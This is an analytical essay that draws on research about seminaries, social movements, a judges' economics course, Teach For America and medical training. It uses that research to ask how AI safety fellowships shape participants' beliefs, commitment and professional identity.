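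Students described their idea of God in the first two surveys. Some descriptions became longer or more abstract, but only three students seemed to have changed their theology substantively. One student wrote in January that they had learned a good deal about the Bible and religious ethics but still believed the same things.

Students' own descriptions of how they had changed made the change sound larger. In January, 13 of the 27 mentioned new knowledge or a shift in their theology. That category includes students who had only learned something, so the count doesn't contradict the smaller figure. But it suggests that asking participants whether a program changed their views could exaggerate its effect.

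Hydinger and colleagues also asked what had influenced the students. In the autumn, 18 of 35 mentioned reading, classes or other intellectual work, and 10 mentioned relationships outside the seminary. In April, 13 of 24 mentioned outside relationships and 10 mentioned intellectual work. Students also wrote more about acting on their faith. In the autumn, only one described a change in how they engaged with the wider world, compared with nine in April. Some had joined protests or community organising.

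This is the best evidence in this report that training can change other things without changing a core belief, but it is weak. Hydinger and colleagues studied one small group without a comparison group, and asked about God only twice, a few months apart. None of the three students with full-time jobs answered all three surveys, and students who were struggling with their faith may have been less willing to reply. The seminary also welcomed many religious views and put little effort into teaching a single theology. A stricter school might have changed its students more.

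### Clergy who stopped believing

Some clergy keep their jobs after losing their faith. *Preachers who are not Believers* (Dennett and LaScola, 2010) reports LaScola's interviews with five Protestant pastors who no longer believed what their congregations thought they did. Two considered themselves non-believers. The other three doubted or rejected a supernatural God but said they believed in something.

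Dennett and LaScola blame much of this on seminary. Students there learn how people wrote, copied, translated and assembled the texts that became the Bible, and it is hard to fit those facts with the idea that every word of it is true. The pastors' own stories, told under false names, support this explanation only in part:

- Wes, a Methodist, began to struggle in college, when a professor pointed out the myths in the Old Testament.
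- Rick, a campus minister, was already agnostic when he enrolled, partly to avoid the Korean War draft.
- Darryl, a Presbyterian, gave up his old idea of the afterlife during his studies but still believes in a God of some kind.
- Adam, a minister in the Church of Christ, learned enough about conflicting manuscripts to pass his exams. He lost his faith more than 20 years later, after reading a book that he hoped would help him defend it.
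- Jack, a Southern Baptist, put the Bible's inconsistencies out of his mind as a student. His doubts grew when he read it closely on his own, years after he had become a minister.

Seminary may have left Adam and Jack with problems they came back to later. Seminary alone can't have been enough, because their classmates heard the same lectures and many rejected them. Wes guessed that a quarter of his archaeology class argued with the professor and that only one or two students out of 30 were open to the material. Hydinger and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which seminary students who had begun to question their tradition commonly attributed this to experiences such as abuse scandals in their churches rather than to academic work.

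Five volunteers also can't show how often this happens, as Dennett and LaScola acknowledge. Both are atheists, and they found the pastors through a progressive Christian organisation and a former minister who campaigns against religion. Clergy whose faith had survived the same courses, or grown stronger, had no reason to come forward.

The interviews are more useful for explaining why people stay. Adam called leading Sunday worship "play acting", and said he would leave if he could find a comfortable job without destroying his family. Jack had debts, a devout wife and no friends outside the church. He said he would give notice that week if someone handed him $200,000. The relationships that help a pastor's career also make leaving harder. Wes was happier in his job and didn't feel like a hypocrite, because he thought he could use religious language to promote liberal and democratic values.

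Other people made it easy for the five to keep quiet about their doubts. When they were ordained, nobody asked any of them whether he believed in God. Several suspected that many of their colleagues shared their doubts, but they were afraid to find out.

### Trainees who arrive worried about AI

The first-year seminarians are probably the closest match for AI safety fellows because they were adults with established views who spent a few months in intensive training. If fellows respond the same way, their estimates of the danger will barely change, but their reasons for concern and what they do about it may change a lot. A survey limited to the probability of a catastrophe would not detect those changes. Fellows could also write down their main reason for concern on the first and last days, and someone who didn't know which answer came first could compare the two.

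Technical knowledge might weaken the AI risk view in some trainees, much as Darryl's studies changed his idea of the afterlife. A fellow who arrives with a simple story about how AI will go wrong may stop believing it after weeks of work on real models, and may then find better reasons to worry or worry less.

If she worries less, she may not say so, especially if her friends and her next job are in the field. The pressure on her is probably weaker than it was on Adam or Jack, because an engineer can use the same skills in another job and doesn't have to lead a congregation in prayer every Sunday. But she might still answer as though she were convinced if her own program or employer runs the survey.

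## Do people join movements because they believe, or come to believe after joining?

Most seminarians believe in God before they enrol, but people sometimes join a political movement before they agree with it. The sociologist Ziad Munson collected the life stories of American anti-abortion activists. According to a book chapter shared by Climate Advocacy Lab, 23% of them supported abortion rights when they went to their first event, and another 20% were undecided.

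Other movements mostly attract people who already agree. Students who applied to spend the summer of 1964 on a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi presumably already supported civil rights. But the strength of their beliefs explained little about which of them went, and their ties to other activists explained more.

### Who went to Mississippi

The campaign, known as Freedom Summer, brought college students to Mississippi to register black voters and draw attention to the state's denial of their rights. Soon after it began, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

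In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used original application forms to compare 720 people who went on the Freedom Summer project with 241 who withdrew, whom he called no-shows. The people who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to others who were going. In his book *Freedom Summer* (1988), McAdam wrote that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed to the project than the no-shows. He concluded, "Attitudes dispose people to action; social structures enable them to act on these dispositions" (quoted in Milan, *Activism and social linkages*, 2017).

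McAdam also considered applicants' "biographical availability", his term for freedom from commitments such as a full-time job, a marriage or children. It is not among the three main differences he reports, perhaps because few people apply for a summer project unless they have the summer free.

The same reasoning limits what the study can show about belief. Beyerlein and Hipp's *A Two-Stage Model for a Two-Stage Process* separates becoming willing to protest from actually protesting. Everyone in McAdam's comparison had already said they were willing, and a student who opposed civil rights would not have applied. Belief may therefore have mainly affected who applied. Similarly, almost everyone who applies to an AI safety fellowship may be worried about AI. If so, their level of worry would do little to predict which of them accept a place.

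Personal ties weren't essential either. About a third of the Freedom Summer volunteers were not part of activist networks. Ties can also hold people back. For example, a student might have a friend who is going to Mississippi but parents who forbid it.

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the same applicants in 1993 to work out which ties matter. They concluded that a tie encourages activism when it supports an identity the person cares about and connects that identity to the movement. A devout student whose church friends see the trip as a Christian duty has such a tie, but a student who plays tennis with a volunteer probably doesn't. It's also necessary that the people whose opinions matter most to the applicant don't strongly oppose her taking part.

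### What the summer did to the volunteers

Freedom Summer seems to have changed the people who went. In a follow-up study completed in 1986, McAdam again compared volunteers with no-shows. The volunteers were more civic-minded, more dedicated to radical politics and more committed to activism, according to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*. McAdam wrote that the summer "effectively resocialized and radicalized the volunteers" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

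This is better evidence of change than most studies of professional schools provide, because the no-shows had applied for the same project and are a fairly good comparison group. But the volunteers already had more activist friends and more experience, and might have stayed more active even if the campaign had been cancelled. McAdam also found that the volunteers who were still activists in the 1980s had stronger links to organisations and to other activists than the rest did. The summer may have mattered partly because it gave people friends who kept inviting them to things.

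McAdam later looked for similar effects in Teach For America, which places recent graduates as teachers in poor schools, and his results contrasted with those from Freedom Summer in Mississippi. Teach For America is selective, paid and leads to a career, so it is closer to a MATS fellowship than Freedom Summer was. It would therefore be unwise to expect a fellowship to change people as much as Freedom Summer did.

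### Activists who joined before they agreed

Munson's book, *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), covers an earlier stage than McAdam's study, whose subjects had already applied. Munson recorded the life histories of 82 activists, according to Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010). They lived in four places with different religious profiles: Boston, Charleston, Oklahoma City, and Minneapolis and St Paul.

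He also studied people who were not activists, and their example shows that conviction alone doesn't make someone an activist. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* explains that many people with similar backgrounds fervently believe abortion should be illegal, but only some of them join the movement. Munson pointed out that tens of millions of Americans are religiously devout and politically conservative, and very few ever protest against abortion.

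In Munson's account, people often come into contact with the movement at a turning point in their lives, usually through someone they know. They take part in an activity and develop firm beliefs about abortion as they continue to take part. For example, a woman who has just moved to a new city might go to a march because a neighbour invites her and she wants company. She hears the arguments, meets people she likes and goes to the next event. A year later she is organising marches and is certain that abortion is wrong.

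Munson wrote, in remarks published by Lehigh University, that activism had also changed the religious beliefs of a significant number of activists, although most people assume that religion motivated them to become activists.

Subtracting the 23% and 20% leaves 57% who presumably already opposed abortion at their first event, so belief came first more often than not, even in a study known for showing that action comes before belief.

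Munson's sample also leaves out people who went to one march and never came back. Suppose 1,000 undecided people attend a march, 20 become convinced activists and the other 980 go home unmoved. A sociologist who interviews activists will only meet people from the group of 20. The interviews would show that a march can lead to conviction, but not that it usually does. Interviews with AI safety researchers who drifted into the field through friends would likewise miss people who had such friends but never joined the field.

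### Friends first, doctrine later

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, found an even stronger role for friendship in a small religious group on the American West Coast. Its members believed that God would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised the group, but Snow and Phillips, in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, identify its members as early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, founder of the Unification Church.

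Lofland and Stark drew on observation inside the group from early 1962 to mid-1963, as well as interviews with converts, their families and people who had shown an interest but not joined. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15. All 15 had met seven conditions:

1. They had felt strong tension for a long time, often over a frustrated ambition or an unhappy marriage.
2. They thought about their problems in religious terms, not psychiatric or political ones.
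3. They found ordinary churches unsatisfying and were searching for something else.
4. They met the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of their studies.
5. They formed a close bond with at least one member, or already had one.
6. They had no close ties outside the group, or none that got in the way.
7. They spent time with committed members every day.

The first six conditions were enough for someone to sincerely profess the doctrine, which Lofland and Stark called verbal conversion. Total converts also gave the group their time and money, which required the seventh condition.

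Lofland and Stark describe the last step in conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Many of the converts they studied grew attached to members while still finding the doctrine doubtful or even bizarre. Lester, a graduate student, had already turned his life over to the group's American leader, Miss Lee, when he told an observer that he hadn't entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect. He said she kept answering his questions and he was beginning to resolve the problems he had found in it.

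Belief could also fade after a relationship pulled someone away. One newly married student began to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife was uncomfortable at the meetings. One night he rushed in crying and said he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

The group's first five American converts agreed with Miss Lee for many months before they did much about it. They became fully committed only after she moved in with a couple among the five, who lived a few dozen yards from two of the others.

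Prior belief mattered here too, but only in broad outline. Every convert had already believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose. Most had expected a vaguely defined "New Age" to arrive gradually, and began to expect an imminent end to the present world only when they converted. Similarly, a newcomer to AI safety who already thinks that technology will transform the world may come to share her friends' view of how and when.

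Lofland and Stark claimed that each of the seven conditions was necessary and that together they were sufficient. Fifteen people are thin evidence for such a strong claim, particularly since the conditions were partly based on those same people. In 1965 they called the model a reasonable starting point for studying other groups, but Lofland later maintained that he had never meant it for wider use, according to Breschel's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*.

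The idea that ties matter has held up better than the full list. Earlier researchers had mostly explained recruitment by people's psychology and motives. In *Social Networks and Social Movements*, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980) argued that a person's chances of being recruited depend largely on whether she has a tie to a member and whether her other relationships keep her from joining.

### Can people remember what they used to believe?

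Converts describe their old lives after they have changed their minds, so their new beliefs shape the story. McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, asks how a sociologist can then use that story to explain the conversion. He suggests that researchers may have mistaken the parts of any good story for the stages of conversion. A story usually has a troubled beginning, a search and a turning point, and all three appear on Lofland and Stark's list.

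Of the conditions on that list, friendship and daily contact have stronger evidence than tension and searching because they are less vulnerable to this objection. An observer can see who lives together and who is friends, but an observer who arrives in 1962 can't check how unhappy someone was in 1958. The first American converts had all joined before the observation began.

Faulty memory could distort Munson's results in either direction. An activist who is now certain that abortion is wrong may forget that she ever thought otherwise, in which case more than 43% joined without agreeing. Or she may exaggerate how strongly she used to support abortion rights, because that makes a better story and audiences may find a former opponent more persuasive. It's hard to say which error is more common. Both seem likely among people who repeatedly tell the story of how they joined, as activists often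 do.

The application forms McAdam studied mostly avoid the problem, because the students filled them in before the summer started. The students could still have exaggerated their commitment to get in, but they couldn't have revised their reasons in light of what happened in Mississippi. An AI safety program that wants to know what its alumni used to believe should read their old application forms before asking them.

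### How movements recruit strangers

Recruitment through friends doesn't explain how a movement reaches people who don't know a member. James Jasper and Jane Poulsen argued in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995) that moral shocks can recruit these people. A moral shock is information or an event that outrages someone enough to make her want to act. The most effective shocks use a symbol that conveys a lot of meaning in a single image. A photograph of a monkey strapped into laboratory equipment, for example, can upset people who have never met an animal rights activist.

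Jasper and Poulsen surveyed protesters against animal experiments and protesters against nuclear power. Fewer of the animal rights protesters named family, friends or earlier activism in other causes as reasons for their involvement. Their movement relied less than the anti-nuclear movement on people who already knew other activists, and appealed more to strangers.

The survey relied on people's own explanations, but people may not know what moved them. A protester might sincerely say that a photograph persuaded her, even though she would have forgotten it within a week if her sister hadn't invited her to a meeting. It also seems more respectable to say that the facts changed your mind than to say that your friends did.

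The sociologist Corey Wrenn says in *A Month of Vegan Research* that most people become vegan because they know other vegans, but that a moral shock might work for people who don't know any. *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy* (Wrenn, 2013) reviews the research and reports doubts about how effective these shocks are.

Arguments about AI can persuade people who have no personal ties to the movement. Some people at the Harvard lecture raised their estimates of the danger without first befriending anyone involved. But the survey there didn't measure whether anyone acted on it afterwards, and McAdam's no-shows suggest that people can care a great deal about a cause and still not take part.

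### Two ways into AI safety

Two hypothetical people, Maya and Daniel, apply to the same AI safety fellowship. Maya has just finished her degree and has no particular opinion about AI when a friend invites her to a weekly reading group. Daniel knows nobody in the field, but he reads a book about the dangers of AI, can't stop thinking about it and keeps reading. A year later, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%.

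A survey on the first day of the fellowship would record them all as already worried when they arrived. If Lofland and Stark are right about friendship, and Jasper and Poulsen are right about strangers, their beliefs may have developed quite differently and may last for different reasons.

| | If personal ties matter most | If arguments and shocks matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's first year | Her worry rises after she makes friends in the group and moves toward their view | Her worry rises when she does the readings, whether or not she likes the group |
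| Daniel's first year | He worries but does little until he meets someone in the field | He looks for a way to help and applies without knowing anyone |
| If both lose touch with the field | Maya's worry fades over some months | Neither changes much until they meet a better argument or new evidence |

Maya's case is harder to interpret because she gets the arguments and the friends at the same time. An organiser could separate the two by randomly assigning half of a course's applicants to do the readings alone and the other half to discuss the same readings in groups. If both halves changed their estimates equally, the readings would explain the change. If only the discussion groups changed their estimates, and each group moved toward the views of its most established members, friendship would look more important. But discussion might also help people understand the arguments, so the organiser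 would need to test for that too.

Attendance is also a poor measure of belief. Snow and Machalek (1983) criticise researchers who count every member of a religious group as a convert, since members can differ greatly in commitment. Maya might attend every week for a year because she enjoys the company and still think the danger is exaggerated.

A fellowship could repeat McAdam's comparison quite cheaply. It would ask applicants how worried they are about AI and how many people they know in the field, then record which of those it accepts decline the place. Ties might matter less than they did in 1964, because a fellow gets a stipend and housing and risks very little by going. A year later, the fellowship could survey both those who came and those who declined. If Daniel had declined and was just as worried a year later, that would be slight evidence that he hadn't needed the fellowship to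 stay convinced.

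## Can a course of a few weeks change how people judge?

A two-week economics course for American federal judges seems to have changed their decisions. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) found that judges who took it later used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulators more often and sent more defendants to prison.

The course is closer in length to AI safety programs than medical school, law school or seminary, which take years. With its long days, it falls somewhere between a BlueDot course and the ARENA bootcamp.

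Graduates' accounts are a poor guide to what a short course does. One appeals judge wrote to the organisers that the course had made at least one issue easier to decide in half of the judge's recent cases. The organisers printed this in their 1982 annual report, but they presumably would not have printed a letter from a judge who had learned nothing. A judge may also feel better able to decide a case and still decide it the same way. Henry Butler, who once directed the program, told judges at the end of each session that if they did their job right, "there really should not be many different results in your cases". Finding out whether he was right required looking at the cases.

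### The course and how judges got in

Henry Manne, a leading figure in law and economics, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976, and it ran once or twice a year until 1998. Law and economics analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. For example, a judge using this approach in an accident case might ask whether preventing the accident would have cost less than the harm it was likely to cause.

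Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the program, which covered a stay at a beachside hotel and welcomed judges' families. But in an early three-week version, classes met six days a week, starting at nine in the morning and sometimes ending after ten at night. Eminent economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson lectured. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

Manne invited every federal judge and admitted them in the order they applied, to avoid any suspicion that he was recruiting judges whom his donors had singled out. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants had to wait for another session. This helps researchers because the organisers couldn't pick judges who were likely to agree with them, as those of a selective fellowship can, and because a judge who had just become enthusiastic about free markets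 couldn't always attend that year.

### Comparing each judge with himself or herself

Ash and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose a judge votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 60% afterwards. Comparing her with her earlier self rules out explanations based on anything permanent about her, such as her upbringing or the party of the president who appointed her. But judges in general may have grown more sceptical of regulation over those years, so the researchers also look at judges on the same court who took the course at a different time. If those judges went from 40% to 45% over the same period, the researchers would attribute 15 percentage points of her 20-point increase to the course.

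The calculation assumes that she would also have moved by five points if she had not taken the course. It also assumes that judges hear similar cases, which they mostly do, because courts assign most cases at random. Judges were no more likely to hear cases about economics after taking the course than before.

Ash and colleagues' main comparison excludes judges who never attended the course, because their decisions were already following a different trend, so the study can't show how those judges would have responded to it. The study also mainly measures short-run effects, since the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too.

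To measure economic language, the researchers started with a short list of terms that mark a legal text as law and economics, such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges seldom use these terms, so counting them would give most opinions a score of zero. Instead, the researchers used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. "Markets" is therefore closer to "economics" than "constitution" is. An opinion gets a high score if its words are close to the terms on the list, even if it contains none of them.

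### What changed in their decisions

The figures below are Ash and colleagues' estimates for roughly the first five or six years after the course, unless the table gives another period. The first four rows cover appeals judges, and the last two cover trial judges.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations (0.47 before 1987) | No clear effect if the comparison includes judges who never attended |
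| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | Judges were already moving this way before the course |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | Up 30 points (5 points over all years) | Only 800 votes, and the 5-point figure could be chance |
| Conservative votes in other cases | Up 6 points | Could be chance |
| Any prison sentence | Up 6 points | Clear only in the first two years or so |
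| Length of sentence | Up about 20% | Depends more on the statistical method |

A rise of 0.36 standard deviations would lift an average opinion above roughly 64% of the others. Judges who took the course adopted concepts from economics but did not use more statistical language afterwards, although Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, thanked Manne for explaining regression analysis.

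The direction of the change in votes against agencies is more believable than its size. According to an appendix, judges in the full sample voted against these agencies 87% of the time, which leaves little room for a 16-point rise.

The prison result is the most surprising, because the course spent little time on criminal law, and economics can support either leniency or severity. The economist Gary Becker argued that harsher penalties can deter crime when the police catch few offenders. But prison is expensive for taxpayers, hurts prisoners' families and stops prisoners from working. Judges may have applied a general way of thinking from the course to criminal cases. The increase was smaller for drug crimes (5 points, against 8 for other crimes), which Ash and colleagues connect with Friedman's support for legalising drugs. However, both estimates are so imprecise that the difference may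 be due to chance.

Ash and colleagues also use the 5-point estimate in the table to calculate that the program could explain about 10% of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. The true effect over all years could be zero, so the calculation deserves little weight.

### Was it the course?

First-come admission made the timing of attendance depend less on a judge's views, but the timing still wasn't random. Judges chose when to apply, and older judges tended to go earlier. In most versions of the analysis, judges were already voting against agencies more often in the three years before they attended. Some of them may have signed up because they were becoming more conservative. The researchers say they can't rule this out, although the earlier trend disappears and the effect remains when they allow each judge to have a separate trend. The language result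 is harder to explain by timing, because they found no such earlier trend for economic language and the effect was stronger in the years when places were scarce.

The study also allows a rough comparison of selection with persuasion. Before the course, participants used slightly more economic language than colleagues on the same court who never attended, by 0.09 standard deviations. The estimated change after the course was about four times as large. Participants also voted against agencies about 4 percentage points less often than those colleagues before the course, so selection can't explain why they did so more often afterward.

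It's less clear how much the course added in the long run. Judges who never attended were learning economics from other sources, and the effect on language is no longer clear when the comparison includes them. The course may have taught some judges early what they would have learned later anyway. The results for language and for votes against agencies hold when each judge's year counts equally, but not when each case does.

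The study also can't isolate the effect of the two-week course. Judges who completed the basic course could take advanced ones on subjects such as antitrust and insurance, and the organisers mailed them material and invited them to other events. Participants were also more likely than other judges to hire clerks from George Mason University's law school, where Manne's center was based. Clerks often help to write opinions, so some of the new language could have come from them.

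The teaching had a political direction even though the list of speakers looked balanced. According to Butler, Samuelson talked about whatever he liked, usually personal investing, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how the weather affects wine prices. George Priest, who regularly taught at the program, said the liberal economists got topics that were unfamiliar to them. "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous," he wrote. The core of the course was the law and economics of the 1970s, whose leading scholars criticised labour and environmental regulation. An AI safety course could similarly invite a researcher who doubts the danger but ask her to explain how neural networks work.

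Judges could learn from teachers whose politics they didn't share. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists held "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he said the course had taught him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

Such a change may be an improvement. Ash and colleagues cite research showing that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges trained in economics, perhaps because those judges understood the subject better. They also argue that economics was especially persuasive because it is a rigorous social science. That may be true, but they studied only one course, and a two-week philosophy course at the same hotel with equally famous teachers might have been just as persuasive.

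### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Selective programs can't use first-come admission, but researchers can compare applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff, who should otherwise be alike. This method is called regression discontinuity. Mo and Conn (2018) used it in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* to study Teach For America, which began using a cutoff score in 2007. Neither applicants nor interviewers knew the cutoff, so an applicant who just missed it was probably about as idealistic as one who just cleared it.

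The cutoff didn't fully determine who served, because Teach For America reconsidered borderline cases and some people turned down their places. Applicants just above the cutoff were about 25 percentage points more likely to serve than those just below. The researchers correct for this by dividing the difference in beliefs at the cutoff by the difference in participation. Suppose applicants just above the cutoff score 2.5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for believing that society is unfair. If being above the cutoff caused only a quarter of them to serve, serving must have raised those people's scores by about 10 points on average.

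Mo and Conn surveyed people who had reached the final round of selection between 2007 and 2013. Participants had finished their two years of teaching from a few months to more than six years earlier. Service lowered their support for the American political system by 10.4 points and their racial resentment scores by 12.6 points. It also made them 7.2 points more inclined to blame poverty on an unfair society than on laziness. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used the same kind of cutoff and also found greater racial tolerance, and its participants became more optimistic about poor children's prospects and more likely to work in education.

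These changes in stated belief are larger than those Erlanger and Klegon found among law students, and selection is a less likely explanation. Only 21% of the people Mo and Conn contacted finished the survey, but response rates were similar on both sides of the cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it were also similar on all 13 background characteristics the researchers checked. Still, the results apply only to people near the cutoff whose participation depended on it. Outstanding applicants certain to get in may have changed less, or more. Alumni also knew what views people expected of them, and the survey recorded what they said, not how they treated anyone.

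Teaching in a poor school for two years is quite unlike an AI safety fellowship. A teacher sees every day how her pupils live, while a fellow can't observe an AI catastrophe and has to rely on arguments and experiments with existing models.

### Why a whole course can leave students unchanged

Economics students have a reputation for being selfish and conservative. Frey and Meier (2005) studied whether students in Zurich gave money to two funds, and found that economics students were about 3 percentage points less likely than others to give to at least one. The gap already existed when students first decided whether to give, before their first economics lecture. This is good evidence that less generous students choose economics, though it doesn't rule out that the teaching also has an effect.

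*Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) used difference-in-differences to test the effect of the teaching itself. It followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including those in four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content, and used experiments to measure how students weighed other people's interests against their own. Using experiments was wise because an economics class might just make people more willing to admit to selfish motives, as Conversable Economist's *Maybe studying economics does not make you selfish* (2024) points out.

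None of the four courses had a discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how selfish they thought other people were. The courses also had little effect on their policy opinions, except that students may have become somewhat less opposed to very restrictive immigration rules.

A whole degree may change people's judgments more than a short course does. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) used surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges and found that studying economics or business moved students to the political right compared with studying natural sciences. Marginal Revolution's *Does studying economics and business make students more conservative?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that academic content and teaching caused the changes, rather than socialization. If that is correct, an AI safety course might also change minds mainly through its readings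 and lectures, even if participants never feel part of a group.

Two weeks of economics affected senior judges, while a university course barely affected undergraduates, possibly because the judges' course gave them tools for decisions they had to make in their work. A microeconomics course gives students no particular reason to become selfish. If that explains the difference, an AI safety course is more likely to change how participants assess a risk or choose a research project than how much they care about other people.

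### From judges to AI safety trainees

The judges were established professionals with jobs for life, so they didn't need to impress an employer in the field. They still had some career incentive, because trial judges who had taken the course were more likely to win promotion under Republican presidents. But most AI safety trainees need a job much more than a sitting judge did.

Trainees might be easier to persuade than judges because they are usually younger and have fewer professional habits. But many already worry about AI when they arrive, which leaves less room for their concern to grow. By contrast, Manne's course attracted judges appointed by both parties, and many of the judges probably had no strong views on economics.

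The biggest advantage of the judges' study is that courts keep a record of what judges do. A vote against an agency affects real people, unlike an answer to a survey. AI safety trainees don't make a series of similar public decisions before and after a course. Researchers can more easily collect trainees' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but a trainee can raise her estimate from 10% to 30% without changing anything she does.

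## Do AI safety programs give people a shared identity?

A trainee can also change a great deal without changing her estimate of the risk. She might move to another city for a fellowship, make most of her friends there and start telling strangers that she works in AI safety, yet still put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. Sociologists call this kind of change professional identity formation, which means coming to see oneself as a member of the occupation and being seen that way by others.

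The most intensive AI safety programs do seem to give people something like a shared identity, but the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of one resident's account of a summer, a survey about stress, and descriptions of the community by a few scholars and a journalist. Research on medical students shows more clearly how such an identity forms.

### How medical students come to feel like doctors

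Jenkins and colleagues describe medical training as a passage from the lay world into the medical one. Students separate themselves from ordinary life partly by doing things other people don't, such as dissecting a human body.

Medical students also try out the role of doctor. They do this in the anatomy lab, where they put no one at risk, and with real patients in clerkships, which are periods of supervised work in a hospital. Students take an active part in the process, using their new medical knowledge to show that they belong and learning how to behave from classmates as well as senior doctors. Jenkins and colleagues trace this view to Becker's group, who denied that students simply absorb the profession's values. The results can be uneven because medical schools now teach more in small groups, and students in different groups learn from different people.

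Other people then have to accept the student as a doctor. Clothes help by showing everyone on a ward who ranks where, since medical students generally wear short white coats and qualified doctors long ones. When a patient treats a student as a doctor, she presumably becomes more likely to feel like one, as more of Huntington's students did each year.

Medical schools also mark the change with a ritual. The University of Chicago started the white coat ceremony in 1989, and Columbia University held the first full version in 1993. Students put on the coat in front of an audience and recite the Hippocratic Oath, which students used to take at graduation. Nearly all accredited American medical schools now hold this ceremony or a similar one. The bioethicist Robert Veatch compared it to a religious conversion and to the ordination of a priest. Some schools hold it before the first class, so it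 can't be a reward for competence, and students promise to become doctors before they have tried out the role.

An identity acquired this way can affect how people work. Jenkins and colleagues cite studies in which limits on working hours threatened surgical trainees' idea of what a surgeon is, and others in which doctors' conduct with patients matched their attitudes to their role. They also report that medical education tends to make students more alike, which can undo a school's efforts to admit a more varied class.

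### Lawyers who keep the job at a distance

People don't always come to identify with the profession they train for. In an earlier article, *Divided Selves* (2017), Bliss applied the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of role distance, the gap a person keeps between herself and a role she performs. A lawyer who drafts contracts competently but tells her friends it's only a job has much more role distance than one who entered the profession to defend tenants and would feel like a different person if she stopped.

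New law students often hope for a job that expresses their personal and political values. Bliss's identity maps suggested that students bound for large corporate firms tended to grow more distant from the lawyer's role as they went through school, while those who went into public interest work tended to keep the role close, overlapping with their race, gender and politics. Both groups were training to be lawyers, so legal education alone doesn't explain the difference. The kind of job they were heading for may have distanced some of them from the role, or students who already thought of law as part of themselves may have held out for public interest jobs.

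Many people take AI safety jobs for the sake of the cause, as they do in public interest law, so we should expect most fellows to see the role as part of who they are. But a good programmer might join a fellowship because the problems are interesting and the stipend is decent, do excellent work for 12 weeks and never think of herself as an AI safety person. If she then took a job in the field, MATS would count her in its figure for graduates working in AI safety just as it would count someone who had rearranged his life around the cause.

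### A summer at Constellation

Someone who spent the summer of 2026 in the Generator Residency at Constellation described what that kind of rearrangement can look like in an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Constellation is a workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area for people from many of the main AI safety organisations.

For some people the separation from ordinary life was drastic. The resident knew students who had run their university's AI safety group full time while doing the bare minimum to stay enrolled. Others had dropped out, left stable careers or moved across the country. In the Bay Area, a newcomer can work, live and eat lunch with AI safety people, go to an AI safety event in the evening and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

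People also picked up each other's mannerisms. A close colleague of the resident said he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of those around him, so much that someone else could tell who had influenced him, and this bothered him. The resident had also changed in whom they talked to, what they talked about and which career choices seemed reasonable, and was mostly glad of it.

The change in what seems reasonable probably matters most. Dropping out of university looks reckless to a student whose friends are all finishing their degrees, but it may look fairly normal once she lives with three people who have done it. She could then drop out without having become any more worried about AI.

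This is one person's observation of one unusually intense place. The resident was also looking for people to join a research project on the subject, and so had a reason to dwell on the more striking examples. The resident does acknowledge in the post not knowing how common these patterns are, and that other high-pressure fields may produce many of them.

It also includes a contrary case, in which immersion seems to have helped push another resident away from AI safety. That person arrived with plenty of connections in the field and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it, but burned out quickly and moved back toward a more conventional career. Living and working among people who talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties apparently made it harder to cope.

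The planned research project, which the resident intends to mentor through SPAR this autumn, could help. It would involve interviews with AI safety workers and, where possible, with relatives, old friends and former colleagues who knew them before they entered the field. A sister may notice that her brother has become more intense or harder to talk to, whereas friends he made last year didn't know him well enough back then to compare. But she would still be relying on memory, as Munson's activists were, and she may not know what he privately believes.

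### The survey behind the burnout figures

The resident cites a survey of around 80 people to suggest that the strain goes beyond one residency. In the survey, 68% had difficulty switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, presented these figures in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice in areas such as AI safety.

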